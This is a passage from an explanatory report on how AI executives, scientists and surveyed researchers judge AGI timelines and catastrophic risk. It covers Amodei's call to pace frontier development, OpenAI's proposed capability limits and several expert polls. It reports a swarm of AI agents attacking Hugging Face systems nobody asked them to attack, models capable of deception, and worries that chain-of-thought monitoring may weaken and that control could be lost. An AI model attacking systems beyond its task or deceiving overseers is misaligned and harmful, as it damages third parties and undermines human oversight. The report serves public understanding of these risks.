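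In the same interview, Musk predicted that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in about five years, and said it would be conceited to think he could control something so much smarter than himself. He proposed giving AI good values. Seven weeks later he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. In October he wrote that super-persuasive AI would overwhelm many people, possibly including him. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) notes that he offered no evidence for this prediction.

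Most of these views are compatible. If disaster is unlikely, abundance is likely and nobody can stop the technology, it makes sense to build it and to welcome a slowdown if rivals agree to one. But a pollster who asked Musk in July whether AI development should stop, and in September whether it should slow down, would have recorded him on opposite sides.

At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, Hassabis called the year's AI hacking incidents "early warning shots". He thought current systems were too weak to do major damage but expected bigger incidents within a year or two if security did not improve, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). Altman's latest concern, from November 2026, is that systems "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond human control. In his 2025 letter, Zuckerberg acknowledged new safety concerns in a sentence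 or two but wrote mostly about what people could do with their own superintelligence.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, have taken the strongest position by joining a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 and no longer works for an AI company. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*.

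| | Is AGI near? | Could it cause a catastrophe? | Should development slow? | What is his organisation building? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | OpenAI knows how to build it (January 2025) | AI far beyond our understanding may escape control (November 2026) | Yes, with limits that can rise later (November 2026) | ChatGPT and its successors |
| Amodei | Two to three years (January 2025) | Yes, including through loss of control (September 2026) | Slow down but do not pause (November 2026) | Claude |
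| Hassabis | Five to ten years (December 2025); two to three (October 2026) | Recent hacks are early warnings (October 2026) | Supported Amodei's call (September 2026) | Gemini |
| Musk | AI will outdo all humans combined in about five years (July 2026) | 10–20% chance of annihilation (March 2025) | Perhaps not (July 2026); supported Amodei's call (September 2026) | Grok |
| Zuckerberg | Superintelligence is in sight (July 2025) | There are new safety concerns to manage (July 2025) | Proposed no slowdown (July 2025) | Meta's AI models |
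| Hinton | Signed a text with no forecast of his own (October 2025) | Yes, possibly extinction (October 2025) | Prohibit superintelligence for now (October 2025) | Nothing |
| Bengio | Signed a text with no forecast of his own (October 2025) | Yes, possibly extinction (October 2025) | Prohibit superintelligence for now (October 2025) | Non-profit work on safer AI |
| LeCun | Not by scaling up LLMs (2025) | Dismisses warnings of extinction | No | AI that learns how the physical world behaves |
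| Marcus | Not by scaling up LLMs (2025) | Worries more about misuse and unreliable systems | Signed the call for a pause (March 2023) | Nothing |

The executives who expect AGI soonest are the ones building it. They may know something outsiders don't, or people who expect AGI soon may go into the business. Their forecasts also help to raise money.

### The joint statements

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it. Hinton and Bengio head the list, which also includes Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. The organisers kept the text short so that people who disagreed on other matters could agree on it. They also wanted experts who took the danger seriously to know how many others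 did. The statement does not commit signatories to any particular action, so someone could sign it and still believe that the best response is to build AI faster and more carefully than anyone else.

Signatories of the October 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. They wanted it to stay in force until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the plan had "strong public buy-in". More than 700 people had signed on the day of release, among them Prince Harry and the Republican strategist Steve Bannon, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Center for AI Safety later counted over 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute almost 65,000. These totals measure how widely the campaign spread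 but, unlike a poll, don't show what share of people agree, since nobody recorded how many saw the text and declined to sign.

The range of people who signed is more informative than the number. The institute's list includes former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, eight Nobel laureates, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The AI executives it names are Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang. The list of prominent signatories does not include Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman, Amodei or Hassabis. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority in 2023, but they did not sign this call to ban what their companies were trying to build.

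The second condition, strong public buy-in, gives public opinion a formal role but would be very hard to apply. In polls on whether AI threatens humanity, the share of Americans concerned has ranged from 45% to 73%, depending largely on the wording. Someone who wanted to show strong buy-in, or a lack of it, could probably find a question that produced that result. The signatories would need to settle the wording, the sample and the required majority in advance.

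In July 2026 employees of the AI companies issued their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatories. It warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

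The employees asked for the means to slow down later if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. This probably explains why so many people with shares in fast-growing companies were willing to sign. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote of a "deadly race" and said that survival required coordination to slow it.

| Date | Text | Signed by | Request |
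|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | *Statement on AI Risk* | Scientists and heads of AI companies | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists, politicians, religious leaders and celebrities | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,171 employees of AI companies | Develop the tools to control the pace of AI research |
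| September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Amodei | Slow down now |

### Amodei's call to slow down

In January 2026, Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought it more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. Later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He did not ask AI companies themselves to slow down until 12 September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026).

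Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had cooperated to break into systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike most warnings about AGI, this one has a date, so by September 2027 it should be possible to say whether AI agents have become capable of such an attack, even if none has taken place.

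Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour, and he thinks a year or two more of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is reasonable for laboratory work, but it omits the time that institutions need. Governments could have used the extra time in 2023 to work out how to inspect AI companies or let them coordinate legally, and neither task depends on how capable the models are.

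His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, as a precedent.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
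3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, mainly China.

Anthropic committed to the first step, which lets outsiders verify a slowdown if one happens but doesn't itself slow anything down. By November, six employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal tools and systems, although the company could redact some confidential information, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026).

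Other AI leaders quickly replied to Amodei's essay. Altman agreed that progress needed to be paced and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. He linked it to Google DeepMind's own proposal for an industry standards body. That fits his remark the following month that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", if he wants the industry to write standards before governments write laws.

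The agreement was only partial. A day after his first reply, Altman said that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, help that Amodei considered necessary for parts of the second step. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported outside evaluators but insisted that a handful of organisations must not control the technology. Both replies appear in The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Governments were less supportive. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

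Amodei returned to the subject at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the overall pace. He called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones.

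A 14-day wait is short. If a company used each model to help build the next and took 90 days per model, the wait would lengthen the cycle by about 16% (14 divided by 90), or less if engineers kept working during the wait. The company would still have time to test the new model before relying on it.

### Altman's limit on superintelligence

The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presented human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to restrict it. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wrote that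 OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

Altman and Brockman think that people could lose control of even a perfectly well-behaved AI system, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Companies and governments under competitive pressure might hand over one decision after another until nobody could take them back. In the standard argument for AGI risk, a system with the wrong goals resists correction, so someone who finds that argument unconvincing could still accept this one.

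OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The tester takes a passage the model has not seen and notes the probability the model gave to each actual next token. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) to the power −1/N. If the passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.04 and the perplexity is about 2.9. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. A better model might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, for a perplexity of about 2.1.

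Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and is hard to dispute, provided that every company uses the same passages and allows for differences in how models divide text into tokens. But it compares models with one another, so a limit "relative to people" would need a human score too. Guessing the next token is also not what most people mean by intelligence, and perplexity doesn't measure a model's goals or what it can do with tools. OpenAI seems to recognise some of these shortcomings, since it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Researchers currently do this partly by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. Brockman warned that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

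Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to companies that didn't. They left society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Judging by the Searchlight quiz, most of the people Altman wants to consult would need the unit explained before they could discuss the limit.

### Are the warnings advertising?

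Critics make three accusations about the motives behind executives' warnings about AGI. The first is that an executive who warns that his product could overwhelm humanity is also telling investors how capable it is. The second is that large companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The third is that the leading company benefits if everybody agrees to slow down.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a version of the third point. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei called for restraint, and was preparing to sell shares to the public on the strength of a $30 trillion potential market. He is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that the industry should not police itself, however sincere its leaders are. Amodei's essay gives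 this objection some support, since in it he promises that developers could gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, questioned Amodei's motives. Quartz read the January essay partly as a "positioning statement". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus with the US securities regulator by the time of the September essay. Hassabis has admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. His forecasts are therefore meant to persuade as well as inform, though that isn't the same as exaggerating for profit.

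The speakers' histories are evidence against the idea that they invented the danger to sell AI. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, before he had helped to found an AI company. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. They may still profit from repeating their warnings now, even if they sincerely believe them.

Sacrifices are better evidence of concern than words, but their size is often hard to judge. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and only OpenAI knows how large that was. Altman won some credit for calling a share offering in 2026 "ill-advised" because of safety concerns. But IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that his chief financial officer had told employees a month earlier that a listing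 could come as early as 2027. If 2027 was already the earliest date, he gave up nothing. Anthropic's six-week delay looks like a larger sacrifice, though Amodei said it was mainly meant to improve the model's security and alignment, which also protects a valuable asset.

Musk has business reasons both to support an AI slowdown and to oppose one. His own AI company would find it easier to catch up if the leaders slowed down. But Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power and provided about 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic really slowed down, SpaceX could lose its largest customer.

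The usual reply to these accusations is that scientists without a commercial stake give the same warnings. An example with invented numbers shows why their warnings are stronger evidence. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious. An executive has a 90% chance of issuing a warning if it is serious and a 60% chance if it is not, because warnings are good for business. On hearing the executive's warning, the listener should raise the estimate to 27% (0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6)). If a retired scientist has an 80% chance of issuing a warning when the danger is serious and a 20% chance when it is not, his warning should raise the same listener's estimate from 20% to 50%. A second scientist's warning would add less if he had read the same papers and discussed them with the first.

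Hinton and Bengio also have some personal interest in the debate. Bengio's non-profit needs donors, and both men have staked their reputations on the warning. But neither gains if investors value an AI company more highly. LeCun has a commercial interest in his scepticism, because his company is betting that LLMs are a dead end.

Hinton and Bengio agree with the executives that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree that companies should carry on towards superintelligence at a measured pace, and they signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Anyone who trusts the two scientists because they have nothing to sell has reason to take the warnings seriously and to be more sceptical of the companies' plans.

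Zvi, who is more worried than Amodei, makes a similar complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. Anthropic's strategy depends on this claim, because the company aims to stay at or near the front and pull other companies towards better safety practices. Zvi thinks that even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate, in which case the strategy speeds up the race without making it safe. He also notes Amodei's admission that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, setting an example is a weaker reason for being first.

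### Do the warnings reach people?

Fewer than half of the Americans in the blogger's online polls could say what Altman is known for, and far fewer knew who Hinton is, although Hinton has less to gain from his warnings than Altman does. Both men have often been in the news since the polls.

Press coverage also changes warnings before they reach the public. In their July 2026 statement, employees asked for the tools to control the pace of AI research, but CBS News presented this as a demand to slow down in its headline, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026). Landymore first writes that Anthropic was holding back the release of its next model, and then that it was delaying the start of training, which happens months before release. Outlook India described the Hugging Face incident as AI agents misbehaving in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging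 Face", but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Readers of that article would not have known why Amodei found the incident so alarming.

Little evidence suggests that naming technology leaders makes a warning much more persuasive. In YouGov's 2023 experiment, reading about the leaders' fears produced no statistically significant increase in support for a pause. Participants in Engagious' focus groups responded better to the story of the Hugging Face attack than to the executives' statements, though this is weak evidence. People who discount a chief executive's opinion of his own product may pay attention to something the product has done.

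In Pew's June 2025 survey, about 5% of all adults gave distrust of AI or technology companies as their main reason for rating AI's risks as high. These people might well agree with Amodei that AI is advancing too fast, but see his warning as another reason not to trust him to handle the problem.

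## What surveys of AI experts add

News reports on AGI often quote the same few people. Most of them run AI companies, and some of the others are well known partly because of their warnings, so their opinions may be unusual among people who work on AI. Surveys of less famous researchers are one way to check this.

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run them since 2016. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, covers the fourth round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. In December 2024 the group emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

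### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18.3%. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

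The average is higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. If five researchers answered 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, the average would be 18.2% and the median 10%. A journalist could therefore accurately report that researchers see either "nearly a one in five chance" or "a one in ten chance" of disaster. The question covered both extinction and a future in which people survive but have permanently lost power, so neither figure is the probability of extinction alone.

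Musk's estimate of 10 to 20% is thus close to the middle of the field. Hinton has said that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, does not seem unreasonable, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. His number matches the researchers' median, but his claim is more alarming because it covers only human extinction and gives a timeframe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives two extremes. LeCun puts the probability of catastrophe below 1%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Nearly half of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave estimates below 10%, so more of them were close to LeCun's view than to Yampolskiy's.

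The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also questions members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

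| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75% would put the overall risk by 2100 at 4% (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2). Killing a tenth of humanity is a lower threshold than killing everyone, so this panel seems less worried than AI Impacts' researchers. But some of those researchers may have been thinking mainly of humans losing power without mass death, which the Institute's question excludes.

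The word "catastrophic" can also cover much smaller events. NDTV reports that more than 270 experts assessed AI risks for the MIT AI Risk Initiative and put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years, defined as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, at 10% if nobody introduces more safeguards. The Institute asked about an event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Its median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a one in four chance of happening by 2031, or roughly 16% overall by 2031. The two results are surprisingly close given how different the death tolls are. The experts may have been thinking mainly of the money, since a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would meet both definitions.

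### When they expect AGI

AI Impacts surveys AI researchers on when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, their combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. Over eight years, the forecast wait fell from 45 years to 18.

Respondents to the same survey gave 2098 as the date when every occupation would be fully automatable, 56 years after their date for every task. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. Researchers know far more about AI than the public does, but their forecasts also depend on how the question is framed.

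Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a later date, based on answers collected in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote sets a higher standard, top human performance.) The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

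The panel's 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI comes at all. The panel puts the chance of AGI this century at 80%, so its overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). By these estimates, AGI becomes more likely than not several years after 2050.

Amodei and Hassabis expect AGI much sooner than this, with forecasts that point to 2027–2029. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The British public, whose median answer to Public First was the 2030s, also expected AGI sooner than both groups of experts.

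Experts can be too cautious, however. The Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model could complete with 80% reliability, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's median prediction, and more than seven months remained for a model to exceed the experts' prediction. This is a single measure of programming ability, and someone could underestimate it and still be right that AI will take decades to master every office job.

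### Whether current methods will get there

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report it published in March 2025. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. LeCun and Marcus agree with the majority. The question covered current approaches in general, so The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is narrower than the result.

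AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were mainly in academia and about 20% were students. They chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. If only 31% chose AGI too, the 76% comes from about 147 people. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be 7 points, which would still leave a large majority.

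The same survey found more caution than hostility towards AGI. Asked to choose, 77% of respondents prioritized AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. A minority wanted to halt AGI research until people could fully control such systems, but most opposed a halt or thought it unenforceable, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*.

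AI has improved a great deal since then. METR's record for reliable software work doubled in the spring of 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face happened that summer. Sceptics could reply that neither is AGI, or that developers have added new methods instead of just scaling up the old ones. The survey asked for a prediction without a date, so it is hard to say what would prove the sceptics wrong.

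A newer poll suggests that opinion has moved. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian site Playtech.ro, reports that 52% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough and 26% thought they might be. The fall from 76% to 52% is larger than chance would explain, but Cybernews asked a different question and its sample was not random.

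In the same poll, 22% of the 103 respondents (23 people) said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Only 20 respondents were sure that current methods could produce AGI, so at least three people said it existed without being sure that current methods could produce it.

| Survey | Answers collected | What AGI has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2042 |
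| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Outperform very good professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 80% chance by 2100; if so, median date 2050 |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 22% say it exists; 66% say it exists or will within five years |

Cybernews had the easiest definition and got the earliest dates, as one would expect. But AI Impacts' definition is harder to meet than the Institute's, because it includes physical work, yet AI Impacts got an earlier date. Definitions therefore explain only part of the disagreement. Much of the rest must come from the choice of experts and the form of the question.

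Researchers who expect AGI soon may still want development to slow. Nearly 40% of those in the Cybernews poll wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same poll, reports that over half wanted to slow or stop it. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad.

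### Researchers who don't know the terms

Field surveyed 111 people about their beliefs and about their knowledge of AI safety research. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS, the conference where the blogger asked people what AGI stood for. In this survey, AGI meant AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

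In the paper's text and table, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%). But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. Someone could consistently hold both views by thinking that a danger deserves research but gets too much publicity. And 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so "catastrophic risks" evidently meant something other than AGI to many respondents. Asked for the biggest misconception about the subject, one wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

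Many respondents did not know the ideas on which the argument for AGI risk depends.

| Concept | What it means | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI with almost any goal will tend to seek things like its own survival | 63% | 21% |
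| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence is the fourth premise of the standard argument. Of the experts surveyed, 21% knew it well or fairly well, another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which is too low.

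AI experts are also often unfamiliar with specialist terms outside AI safety. In the same survey, 43% were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning, and 41% with Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model. Some respondents also accepted an idea without knowing its name, as members of the public do with AGI. Although 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the name for this idea.

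Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The difference was larger for scalable oversight: 15% of those familiar with it thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who weren't. But only about 25 people were familiar with it, so the 15% is about four people.

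Field's recruitment could have produced some of this correlation. He sent the survey to safety researchers from an AI safety fellowship that also funded the study. They knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, as one would expect of people who chose that career. Only seven of them appear to have rated the statements, since the published averages are all exact sevenths, but in such a small survey seven people with extreme answers can noticeably strengthen a correlation. Recalculating it without them would show how much.

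Field also tested his explanation with an experiment. He randomly assigned respondents to read a summary of the case for concern by Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. If sceptics had simply never met the arguments, one might expect reading Russell to change some minds. But with about 90 people finishing the reading across four groups, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, and someone who has dismissed an idea for years may need more than a short passage to be persuaded.

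### Where the public differs

For the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts had written papers for or spoken at at least one of 21 conferences, on subjects ranging from AI research to business and ethics.

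| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
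| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

None of this survey's main results concerns AGI, superintelligence or extinction, so people who cite it as evidence that experts are calm about AGI overstate what it shows. The public was much more pessimistic than the experts about AI overall and about jobs, but the two groups agreed on inaccuracy, bias and regulation.

The size of the gap depends partly on which experts replied. Of the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women thought AI would be good for the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%. Pew did not weight the expert sample, because nobody knows the make-up of the profession.

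The Forecasting Research Institute asked a very similar question in spring 2026. Of its experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, almost exactly Pew's figure. But 42% of its public panel also expected this, compared with 17% in Pew's survey. The Institute weights this panel to match the population, but many of its members were especially engaged participants in earlier research, who are probably more interested in AI than most people. Different answer options may also explain some of the gap.

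Even this friendlier public was less optimistic than the experts, but it also expected less harm. The median member of the public gave a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The public also expected AI to matter less. On a scale of technological importance with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8, the average forecast for AI in 2040 was about 7.3 among the public and 8.1 among experts. Someone who expects AI to be about as important as the credit card has less reason to fear a disaster, but may still dislike AI's effects on jobs and schools.

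The Institute's articles give no figures for the public's views on when AGI will arrive or on a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. A direct comparison on AGI risk would require the public and the experts to answer the same question, either on one of those topics or YouGov's question about the end of the human race.

### Who replies, and who counts as an expert

About one in ten of the researchers invited by AI Impacts replied, and Field estimates a similar rate. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results exaggerate worry. For example, 51% of respondents gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share among everyone invited would be only about 34%. If the unworried were twice as likely to reply, it would be about 68%. AI Impacts found in its previous survey that most groups of researchers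 replied at similar rates, which is reassuring, but it could not compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who did not.

The surveys defined experts differently. Field accepted people with a year of professional experience in machine learning, while AI Impacts required a publication at a leading venue. That requirement probably leaves too few people from the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less. Experts' opinions also vary with where they work. In Pew's survey, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business. The company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* may therefore know things about the newest models that most surveyed researchers do not, but they may also have reasons to trust their employers too much.

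People can keep quoting expert forecasts after they have been updated. In February 2025, Field gave AI Impacts' median date for machines to surpass humans as 2061. That was the 2016 result, and the group had already published an updated median of 2047.
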